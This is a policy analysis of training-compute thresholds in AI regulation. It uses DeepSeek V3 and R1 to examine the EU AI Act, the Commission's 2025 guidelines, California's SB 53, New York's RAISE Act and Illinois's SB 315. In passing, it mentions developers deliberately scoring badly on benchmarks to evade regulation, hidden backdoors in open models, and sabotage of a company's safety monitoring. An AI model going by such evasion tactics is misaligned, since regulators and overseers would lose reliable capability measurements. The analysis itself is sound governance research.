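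Epoch AI took the numbers of questions and solutions from DeepSeek's earlier work, but the settings that Guo and colleagues later published are far smaller. With 10,400 steps of 512 solutions each, and the same average length, the formula gives about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, a hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate. Even if every solution had run to the maximum length, the formula would give only about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, though it understates the compute that attention uses in very long texts.

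The reported chip time also implies less than a fifth at any realistic speed. Even at their full 8-bit peak speed, the chips would have performed only about 10^24 FLOP in the hours reported for R1-Zero and R1 together. The final fine-tuning used even less compute: the longer version of the R1 paper lists about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, and two passes over them would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP.

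If DeepSeek's figures are right, R1 cannot have used much more than 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP in total, and it probably used very little more than V3. R1 would have reached the EU threshold only if its post-training had used twice as much compute as V3's whole training run. The EU's decision to count post-training therefore makes almost no difference to R1, even though post-training made it famous.

This could change as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. That compute would count towards the EU's total, but not under a rule of the kind Heim and Koessler recommended, which counts only the main training run.

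No law that counts training compute can register the compute people spend when they use a model. Guo and colleagues had R1-Zero attempt each AIME problem 16 times and took its most common answer. Its score rose from 77.9 to 86.7 per cent, with no further training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this kind of scaling "threatens to break this entire approach" of training-compute thresholds. He cites research suggesting that ten times more compute at the time of use often improves performance as much as three to ten times more compute in the main training run. His rule of thumb is

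effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of use,

where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual compute for each task could then perform like one trained with nearly 10^27.

By the same rule, a model with V3's training compute would need about five times the usual compute per task to perform like a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, and about 130 times to perform like one trained with 10^26. Based on the research Ord cites, the second figure could be anywhere from about 30 to 900 times.

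Ord acknowledged that many methods stop improving beyond a certain point, so someone who gave an older model 100,000 times the compute would probably waste most of it. Extra thinking also helps most with tasks that have checkable answers or many steps. But he thought developers were quickly finding ways to overcome these plateaus, and noted that OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

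The compute needed for each task also limits how far such abilities spread. If each task takes a hundred times more compute, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks, and a downloaded model is less useful to someone without many chips. This gives some protection against large-scale harm, such as mass surveillance, but much less against a person who needs a good answer to a single dangerous question.

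Counting the compute used to run a model toward the legal threshold would be awkward, because the total would depend on what each user does with the model, whereas a training threshold applies to the model itself. Ord instead suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long reasoning. That rule would have covered R1, but regulators would have to decide which models qualify, and the lower threshold would become outdated like any other.

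Reasoning models mainly undermine the idea that a regulator can know before training how capable a model will be. A developer can still report the compute of the main training run in advance, but the same base model may then become V3 or R1. R1 may also perform quite differently with one attempt at a problem than with sixteen.

### Whether compute still determines capability

Van der Geest goes further and describes the link between compute and capability as "increasingly tenuous". She compares compute to a car's horsepower, since a lighter car with a weaker engine may still be faster. The comparison is fair when two developers use different methods. V3 was trained with about a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B and beat it on most tests, so a regulator who ranked the two by FLOP would have put them in the wrong order.

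DeepSeek found ways to get more from each operation, but nothing about V3 suggests that more operations would have stopped helping. General scaling formulas predict its compute quite well, and its developers trained a very large model on a very large amount of text. After R1's release, OpenAI's researchers similarly argued in public that better algorithms and more compute complement each other.

Heim and Huang described this in terms of the access and performance effects, and expected the largest companies to benefit too, since they could adopt the methods DeepSeek had published. A company that used V3's methods with 10^26 FLOP, thirty times V3's compute, could expect a considerably better model. Heim and Huang were glad that DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,000 H800s rather than 200,000 of Nvidia's latest chips.

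DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also thought compute mattered. Heim and Huang quote him as saying that "our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips", and that the company needed four times as much computing power to get comparable results. His estimate is hard to reconcile with V3's advantage over Llama, but it suggests that he had not found a way to do without compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* likewise describes a shortage of compute as a huge handicap. A company with few chips can stay close behind the leaders by using its chips well, but it cannot run as many experiments, train models as large or serve as many people.

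These arguments counter the claim that compute has stopped mattering, and they give regulators a reason to keep watching the largest training runs, where the strongest models will probably continue to appear. They do not justify using a compute threshold to catch every model with a dangerous capability.

Heim largely accepts this. On the Just Security podcast, he said that compute was still important but "just less important to achieve a given capability over time". He and Huang wrote that AI capabilities will inevitably spread, and that governments have to strengthen society's defences as well as control access to chips. In his Just Security article, he recommends keeping Chinese open models out of critical American systems and funding research into hidden backdoors, neither of which depends on how much compute was used to train a model.

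The remaining defence of thresholds is that testing the leading models first gives regulators advance warning. DeepSeek's releases give some idea of how long that warning lasted. V3 came seven months after GPT-4o. R1, which anyone could download, came four months after OpenAI announced o1 and about a month after o1's full release.

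## How the European Union responded

In the spring of 2025, a few months before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier gave a statement on the Act's compute threshold to Out-Law, a legal news service. He said that many models had probably already exceeded the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less. He thought the threshold should change over time and be supplemented by benchmarks and other measures of capability. His statement appears in Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*.

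If many models exceed the threshold, the Act's strictest duties fall on some that are no longer among the most advanced, and regulators have more models to examine than they can handle. That is a reason to raise the threshold. But if a developer can match the leading models with a third of the threshold compute, the presumption misses models that the Act's definition covers, which is a reason to lower it.

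To cover V3, the Commission would have had to lower the threshold to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A threshold that low would also have covered Falcon 180B, an older and much weaker model that took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

Pinsent Masons thought raising the threshold would suit the political climate. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness had cited the Act's extra requirements for general-purpose models as an obstacle to innovation, the American vice-president JD Vance had attacked European AI rules, and the Commission's president had promised to cut red tape. The firm also thought the Commission would very likely consider designating a mainstream app like DeepSeek, even if its model fell below the threshold.

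### The case for raising the threshold to 10^26

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, had by then assembled outside experts to work out how to classify models under the Act, and it published six of their studies in October 2025. In the study on compute, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They argue that 10^25 would catch too many, including earlier-generation models that probably pose no systemic risk.

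Two of the study's four authors had already taken part in the debate. Lennart Heim co-wrote the 2024 defence of thresholds as an initial filter, and Jaime Sevilla co-wrote Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress. The study does not represent the Commission's position, and not every author endorses every claim in it.

With the threshold at 10^25, the presumption covers Llama 3.1 405B but not V3, which beat it on most tests. A threshold of 10^26 would have removed this inconsistency by excluding both models, but a company using V3's methods could then train a model with almost thirty times V3's compute and still stay below it. Erben and colleagues accept that some capable models will fall below the threshold. They expect abilities that first appear in the largest models to spread to models trained with less compute, and would rather deal with that through other rules. They would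 lower the threshold only as a last resort, because that would also bring in many old models.

The higher number would not stay suitable for long either. Erben and colleagues put the growth of training compute at four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, runs grow tenfold in 17 to 20 months, after which 10^26 would be where 10^25 had been. They discuss three ways of keeping the threshold up to date:

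- Regulators could tie it to the largest known training runs, for example by setting it at a tenth of the largest.
- They could review it at fixed intervals. The study's summary suggests twice a year, looking at how many models the threshold catches, how much recent models have improved and how fast efficiency is rising.
- A permanent expert body could assess it continuously. The full text leans towards this option because such a body would build up expertise and could react to a sudden breakthrough.

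Tying the threshold to the largest runs would need the least judgement, but the leading companies could influence it by choosing what to disclose, and it would not account for better algorithms. For example, a threshold of a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B's compute would have been 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. V3 would have fallen just below it, at 3.3 × 10^24, or 3.7 × 10^24 by its engineers' own count. If the regulator had known of a larger run, the threshold would have been further above V3.

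Erben and colleagues also warn that compute thresholds would become useless for prevention if developers stopped training larger base models and instead kept improving existing ones with post-training that uses little compute. Capabilities would then rise while total compute hardly changed. They saw no sign of this, since training runs were still growing, but R1 looks like an early example. The study relies on an estimate that post-training took about 20 per cent of R1's compute, whereas the chip-hours DeepSeek later published for it come to only about 5 per cent of V3's. R1's success makes the danger more serious than the study suggests, although one company's success doesn't mean that the leading developers have stopped building larger base models.

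Replying to Hooker, they argue that regulators need not lower the threshold when systemic risks appear in smaller models, because the Commission can designate those models individually. That works only if the Commission notices them in time. One of the study's proposals, intended to catch false reporting, could help. Regulators would compare a model's performance with its declared compute and investigate any model that did unusually well. V3 would have stood out on this test. Even if an investigation had found that DeepSeek had reported its numbers honestly, it would have drawn the regulator's attention to a highly capable model below the threshold.

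### Measuring capability with benchmarks

Another of the six studies proposes a way to measure high-impact capabilities directly. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, start from the observation that a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. They use principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to turn this shared pattern into a single score:

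1. Regulators test many models on several benchmarks.
2. For each benchmark, they subtract the average score and divide by a measure of the spread, so that no benchmark dominates merely because of its scale.
3. They find the weights, of a fixed overall size, that make the weighted sum of scores vary as much as possible between models.
4. They calculate the same weighted sum for a new model and compare it with that of a reference model chosen as the borderline.

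Hobbhahn and colleagues tried this on 33 models with four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, the hardest level of the MATH collection, and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. With each benchmark result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, they obtained

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25.

The weights look uneven mainly because results vary more on some benchmarks than on others. After the adjustment in step 2, each benchmark contributes between 23 and 26 per cent, so a simple average would rank the models in much the same way. This one score accounts for 69 per cent of the variation in the results. Leaving out any one benchmark changes the ranking only slightly.

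V3 came fifth with 1.83, just ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 1.78. GPT-4o, which the researchers arbitrarily chose as the borderline, scored 0.99, and Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.52. A capability threshold at GPT-4o's level would therefore have covered V3 and left out Llama, whereas the compute threshold does the opposite.

The results also give some independent support to DeepSeek's own benchmark claims. Hobbhahn and colleagues ran the tests themselves and filled a few gaps statistically. They recorded 76.3 per cent for V3 on MMLU-Pro, compared with the 75.9 DeepSeek had reported, and 55.1 per cent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 59.1.

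But the trial also produced some obvious errors. R1 came 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of space before giving an answer. Llama 2 7B, a small and much older model, has a higher mathematics score than V3 in the results table, which is hard to believe. The researchers call the trial a proof of concept and say a real system would need much more rigour. R1's result shows that a benchmark can also miss a leading model if the testing procedure doesn't suit the way the model works.

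To limit the cost, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest testing in stages. A model that scored below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The rest would take the science and mathematics tests, and only those that did well enough would go on to the more expensive tests of programming and machine-learning work. Developers might make their models score badly on purpose to avoid regulation, but low scores would hurt their reputation with customers. If a regulator got better results with the same methods, the regulator's results would replace the developer's.

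The main drawback is that nobody can run these tests before training. If a developer publishes a model's weights as soon as the model is ready, as DeepSeek did, regulators have no time to act on the results. The tests also measure general ability rather than dangerous skills such as helping to make a biological weapon. They could supplement a compute threshold, as Regnier suggested, but they could not identify models in advance as a threshold can.

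The borderline would also have to move. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the method every six months, and by July 2025 they considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. The preview version of o1 scored 2.79 in their trial, well above V3, so V3 would have counted as one of the most advanced models at the beginning of 2025 but probably not by the summer.

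Another study in the collection is about reach, or how widely people use a model, which is one of the Act's criteria for designation. DeepSeek's reach is hard to measure because the criteria refer to registered business users and end-users, and a company that downloads V3 and runs it on its own machines need not register with DeepSeek. The official count could therefore be low even if many people use the model.

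### The guidelines of July 2025

In July 2025, two weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began, the European Commission explained how it would apply the Act. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) left the 10^25 threshold unchanged. Changing it would have required a delegated act. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

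The Commission's guidelines add a second, lower compute threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose at all. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. It chose this figure because it is typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that corresponds to about 17 trillion tokens.

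The consultation draft had proposed 10^22, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. The Commission raised the figure because its examples of smaller models came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it considered those models unrepresentative of the ones the Act should cover.

The Commission allows exceptions to the 10^23 FLOP threshold in both directions. A model that only plays chess is not general-purpose even if training it took 10^24 FLOP, and a model below 10^23 is general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. The 10^25 threshold is less flexible, since a capable model below it normally enters the stricter category only if the Commission decides that it should.

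In the guidelines, the Commission also says it expects the standard for "most advanced" to change as models improve, rather than stay at a fixed level of capability. This is close to the dynamic reading that Hacker and Holweg later argued against. It allows providers of older models to argue for leaving the category by submitting benchmark results that show newer models have overtaken theirs. Their duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission does not accept safety measures as a reason for leaving, because in its view a model with such measures still poses risks that its provider must manage.

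This partly relieves one of the pressures Regnier described, since models that exceed the threshold but have fallen behind can leave the category. It does much less about efficient models like V3. Under the Act, a model with high-impact capabilities belongs in the category whatever its compute, but the Commission had not yet adopted a delegated act specifying how to test for those capabilities. Until it did, the provider of a model below 10^25 normally had no duty to notify the Commission, however capable the model was.

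### What the guidelines mean for V3 and R1

DeepSeek released both models before the duties began, so they are useful mainly for seeing how the Commission's rules would treat a similar developer. The rules apply as follows:

1. V3 produces text and took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 33 times the 10^23 criterion. It is clearly a general-purpose model.
2. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model's life. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, so V3 and R1 count as one model and their training compute adds up.
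3. At the average speed of V3's main run, the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for R1 come to about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is then about 3.5 × 10^24.
4. This is 35 per cent of the threshold, so the Act does not presume high-impact capabilities and DeepSeek would not have to notify the Commission.
5. The Commission could still designate the model on the basis of its capabilities and impact.

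If DeepSeek kept improving the same base model, the additional compute would count towards the same total. Under the guidelines, providers should monitor that total throughout a model's life, even if they expect to stay below the threshold.

Synthetic data and distillation could complicate step 3, since V3 learned from solutions written by an internal reasoning model. The Act's preamble lists generating synthetic data among the activities that count. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this but recommend leaving out synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models. They would count compute that directly changes the final model's parameters or produces training material specific to the model at that moment. If a finished teacher model guides the training in this way, they would count the compute used to run it but not to train it.

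This test includes the solutions that R1 generated during its reinforcement learning, because they depended on what the model could do at each step, but excludes those that the internal model generated for V3, because DeepSeek could have used them to train something else. Erben and colleagues give a practical reason for leaving such data out. A developer may keep one answer out of ten or one out of a hundred, so the same example can represent very different amounts of compute.

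Even if everything counts, the amounts are small for DeepSeek. Generating R1's 805,000 fine-tuning examples, which averaged 5,355 tokens, would take about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, assuming two operations per active parameter per token and ignoring the extra work of attention. If DeepSeek had discarded 99 of every 100 attempts, it would have needed about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1 per cent of V3's training compute. The total would still be below half of the threshold if it also included the full training of V3's internal teacher.

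The counting rules would matter more for a training method that relies heavily on generated data. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 540 times as much computation as training on it. If developers began to train language models this way, including or excluding generation could change the compute total by far more than the gap between V3 and the threshold.

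V3 could have crossed the threshold under a much broader rule that counted the full training compute of every outside model whose answers a developer had used. GPT-4 alone took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so deliberately training on its answers would put almost any model above 10^25. Erben and colleagues reject this approach because nobody can reliably work out how much of the outside model's training compute benefits the new model. The rule would also be impractical for DeepSeek's rivals, since many ordinary web pages now contain answers from other companies' models.

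The classification matters especially to developers who give their models away. Under the guidelines, a provider of a free and open-source model without systemic risk does not have to supply technical documentation or appoint a representative in the EU. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content. If the Commission designated the model as having systemic risk, the provider would lose these exemptions and take on the extra duties for such models.

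Those duties would begin only when the Commission informed the provider of its decision. The delay may be tolerable for a model available only through a company's own servers, because the provider can still restrict access or add safeguards. DeepSeek, however, published the weights of V3 and R1 and cannot take back the copies people have downloaded. Designation could make the company test and report on its model, but it would come too late to stop the model from spreading.

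V3 was also a weaker candidate for designation by the time the duties began in August 2025, because newer models had overtaken it and the Commission expects the standard to rise. R1 was a stronger candidate. In DeepSeek's own tests, it scored 84.0 per cent on MMLU-Pro and 71.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond, while Hobbhahn and colleagues measured 81.3 and 71.7 per cent for the preview version of o1. The testing conditions differed, but the scores suggest that R1 was close to the standard Hobbhahn and colleagues considered realistic that summer.

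Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model normally counts as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For V3, that threshold is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of the relevant legal figure, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

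R1 shows how poorly the one-third rule fits reasoning models. DeepSeek turned V3's base model into R1 with about 5 per cent of V3's chip time, and the result was far better than V3 at mathematics and programming. If another company had done the same work, the rule would not normally have made it the provider of R1. The Commission could still hold such a company responsible, because it calls the rule indicative and says the test is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It also expects few modifications to reach the one-third threshold for now. But a company that relied on the threshold alone could make a model far more capable without taking on any of a provider's duties.

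Nine months after the guidelines, in April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to updating the 10^25 threshold, according to Bertuzzi.

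## How American drafters responded

American lawmakers had more freedom than the European Commission. After the veto of SB 1047 and the revocation of Executive Order 14110, states could choose a new threshold or a different measure. California, New York and Illinois all chose 10^26 operations, the figure from Biden's order and thirty times what DeepSeek used for V3. They changed the rules around that figure, but the reasons on record have little to do with DeepSeek.

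### Federal changes in early 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, a week before Nvidia's shares fell. The Republican Party had promised the revocation in its July 2024 platform, five months before V3 was released.

In mid-January, also before the market reacted, the Commerce Department published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which restricted exports of advanced chips and some model weights. It covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but exempted openly published models and closed models less powerful than the best open one. The comparison with open models could only loosen the rule, since a strong open model like V3 could free weaker closed models from the controls but was itself exempt.

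In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with countries it treated as second-tier.

### California's expert report

Newsom asked for expert advice on AI policy in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047. The working group published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) in March 2025 and the final text in June. The report takes no position on any bill, but it discusses thresholds at length and draws on DeepSeek twice.

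They cite R1 as evidence that models now need less training compute to reach a given level of performance, and attribute this to inference scaling, the use of more compute when a model answers. That explanation leaves out V3, which already took relatively little compute to train and came close to the leading chat models without R1's long reasoning.

Bommasani and colleagues sort possible thresholds by what they measure: the developer (for example, its number of employees), the money or compute used in development, the model's test results, or its impact, such as the number of commercial users. They advise lawmakers to start from the law's purpose. A law meant to spare start-ups could use head count or revenue, while one meant to prevent misuse of dangerous capabilities could use tests for those capabilities.

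Practical considerations may then favour a cruder measure. Test results, for example, are available only after training, and user numbers later still. Outsiders also need to be able to check the measure. Bommasani and colleagues point out that outsiders can rerun a capability test but may have to monitor a developer's chips to verify its compute. Anyone can download V3 and test it, but DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, and no cloud company could confirm its chip-hours.

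Bommasani and colleagues cite DeepSeek a second time when they argue against thresholds based on the developer's size. They say it showed that small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models, which a size test might miss. Such a test might also cover huge companies from other industries that are only trying out AI.

They conclude that a compute threshold "should not be used alone" but may work as an initial filter, much as Heim and Koessler had recommended before V3. One of their reasons is that rapid efficiency gains may require very frequent updates to the threshold. But they call this weakness well established, and the only recent developments they list are the shift towards inference compute and the difficulty of accounting for distillation and synthetic data. So V3 probably did not change their view of compute thresholds much.

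They also want lawmakers to be able to replace the measure as well as the number. They cite the EU's designation criteria and scientific panel as an example of flexibility. The Institute for Law & AI, commenting on the draft, likewise defended thresholds as a normal tool of government but accepted that better algorithms could make a compute threshold obsolete.

### SB 53 in California

California Senator Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was much narrower than SB 1047. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) describes the bill as carrying out the working group's recommendations, with a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

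California's law defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. Because both kinds of operation count, a developer cannot avoid the threshold by switching number formats. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The reinforcement learning used to train R1 would therefore count.

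A developer that has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. When it releases one, it must publish a short transparency report with details such as the model's intended uses. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models.

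The revenue test applies only to developers already above the compute threshold, so it can reduce a developer's duties but cannot extend duties to a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. This avoids one of the two problems that Bommasani and colleagues raised, since a large retailer that only experiments with AI is not covered. The other problem remains, because a small company with a very capable model would escape the heavier duties even if it used more than 10^26 operations.

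The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for instance by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. This definition does not depend on the size of the company or its training run.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definitions, including "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that these recommendations go to the legislature, which would have to pass a new law to act on them. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations when Newsom signed the bill will take about 2.5 × 10^25 by the first report's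 deadline.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. The committee's analysis says that, to address opposition concerns, legislators replaced this power with the yearly recommendations, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. So as the efficiency argument spread, California ended up with a weaker way to update its compute threshold and no way to cover models below it.

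Some evidence suggests that the working group's concerns about efficiency influenced the review. The bill was meant to implement the group's recommendations, which included adaptable thresholds, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee gives technological advances as the reason for revisiting the definitions. But the idea predates DeepSeek-V3, since SB 1047 had already included a provision letting a state agency replace its compute figures.

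The committee also names R1 as an example of a modern frontier model, while explaining that frontier models are generally those that take the most compute to train. R1 does not fit that explanation, nor is it a frontier model under *California SB 53* (2025). In the act's findings, the California Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. Lawmakers therefore knew that the act could miss a dangerous model and chose to deal with that problem later. Until then, the law encourages but does not require developers to report serious incidents involving models below the threshold.

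### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), that version defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one distilled from such a model. JD Supra adds that a distilled model's compute cost had to exceed $5 million. The duties applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models.

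The distillation clause could have covered a cheap model distilled from an expensive one, regardless of how much compute the cheap model's own training used. The clause's $5 million figure is close to the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3, but the similarity does not show that the drafters had V3 in mind.

The clause would not have covered V3 either, even if DeepSeek had deliberately trained it on an American model's answers, because the teacher model had to be a frontier model itself. Maldonado writes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the first model to pass 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, two months after V3. If that is right, V3 could have had such a teacher only if a company had kept one private.

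Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after negotiating changes with lawmakers. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the amendment with those changes on 27 March 2026. The amended act uses California's definition of a frontier model and has no cost test or distillation clause. The wording that IRMI reproduces includes later training in the compute total. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that a revenue test now determines which developers count as large.

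One of these changes, the removal of the $100 million cost test, could broaden the law. At the rate implied by DeepSeek's own cost estimate, 10^26 operations would have cost about $170 million, but falling chip prices could eventually have brought the cost below $100 million. Without the test, the law would still cover models trained with that much compute.

The other changes do narrow the law. A start-up that spent $200 million on training a frontier model would have had the full duties under the 2025 bill, even with no revenue. Under the amended act, the extra duties for large developers do not apply to it until its revenue passes $500 million. The amended act also drops the distillation clause, so it no longer covers any model trained with less than 10^26 operations.

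Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes how lawmakers replaced much of the text with language from California's law. Both accounts are about lighter burdens and consistency between states. Removing the distillation clause would have been an odd response to DeepSeek, since many people were then crediting distillation for the company's success.

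### SB 315 in Illinois

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The act uses the same two tests, 10^26 operations for a frontier model and $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as the RAISE Act. The drafters modelled the law on those of California and New York, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the compute figure to Biden's order.

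The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, defines a frontier model in practically the same way as California's law. The legislators were willing to depart from California's law elsewhere. Their bill requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028, a duty that California had dropped. It also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

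That version also requires a yearly state report with any recommended updates to the act, but only from January 2029. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations when the law takes effect will take about 1.1 × 10^25 by then.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls Illinois's tests "materially identical" to those in the other two states. This helps developers because they can check once whether they have duties in all three. It also makes the threshold harder to change. If one state lowered it in response to better algorithms, the same model could count as a frontier model there but not in the other two.

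Maldonado thinks the definitions may diverge anyway, and wants Congress to act. She makes the familiar criticisms of a fixed threshold, and cites an Epoch AI projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill in the House of Representatives, nevertheless used the same threshold. Maldonado would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly.

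### The five rules applied to V3

Training V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 operations and reportedly cost $5.6 million. The enacted laws also count later training, so the table uses about 3.5 × 10^24 for those laws, the combined total for V3 and R1.

| Rule | Compute test | Test based on money | Other way to qualify | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (final text, vetoed in 2024) | More than 10^26. V3 reached 3.3 per cent. | Training cost above $100 million. V3 reached under 6 per cent. | Fine-tuning a model already covered. DeepSeek trained V3 from scratch. | Not covered, because V3 fails both main tests |
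| RAISE bill (June 2025) | More than 10^26. V3 reached 3.3 per cent. | Compute cost above $100 million. V3 reached under 6 per cent. | Distillation from a frontier model, at a cost above $5 million. V3 cost enough, but has no known teacher above 10^26. | Not covered by either route |
| RAISE Act (as amended in March 2026) | More than 10^26. V3 and R1 reached 3.5 per cent. | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties only | None | Not covered, because of the compute test |
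| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Same as the amended RAISE Act | Same | None | Not covered, for the same reason |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Same | Same | None | Not covered, for the same reason |

Even billions of dollars in revenue would not have changed any of these results, because V3 was below the 10^26 threshold and DeepSeek was therefore not a frontier developer. The laws' geographical limits probably make no difference either. New York's act, for example, applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and DeepSeek offered its app to Americans.

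A law would have covered V3 only if it gave models below the compute threshold another way to qualify. SB 1047's early clause on models with similar capabilities and the broader first version of SB 53 might have done this, but legislators dropped both.

### Regulating companies instead of models

A test based on money can replace the compute threshold instead of adding to it. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed generally regulating the large companies at the frontier, whatever models they train. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They call the figure illustrative and say a law could measure spending on compute instead.

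According to Caputo (2025), one advantage of rules based on compute is that they apply mainly to a few large companies, which can best bear the burden. Ball and Ramakrishnan want to keep that advantage without measuring each model's compute. Like Ord, they expect reasoning models to make training compute a worse guide to capability, and they think AI systems may further weaken the link between the two by helping to find more efficient designs.

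Their main examples come from OpenAI. Its reasoning model o1-mini did better than many leading models in mathematics and programming, though it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in those subjects. They mention DeepSeek only as one of the companies that copied OpenAI's approach.

They also think that training compute will become harder to define. Lawmakers would have to decide, for example, whether to count a run that failed and had to start again, or whether a smaller model also counts if it is built on a better design that a model above the threshold discovered. States might decide differently, and developers could exploit unclear rules to stay just below the threshold.

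Basing the law directly on dangerous capabilities would avoid these problems, but it would give developers a reason not to look for such capabilities, since they would be regulated only once they found one. Maldonado's capability-based definition has the same serious problem unless someone other than the developer does the testing.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, which American law often regulates as institutions because their products change quickly and a failure in one part can endanger the rest. Some risks at an AI company are not tied to any single model. A spy might steal an important algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety monitoring systems. Regulating the company also removes the need to decide when an updated model counts as a new one, since the company can report on major changes at regular intervals.

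SB 53 partly takes this approach. Its heavier duties cover a company's internal governance and security as well as its models, but they apply only if the company has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss such a combination as a possible intermediate step. They also mention laws that would apply to any developer meeting either a model test or a spending test, which would cover more developers than California's law does.

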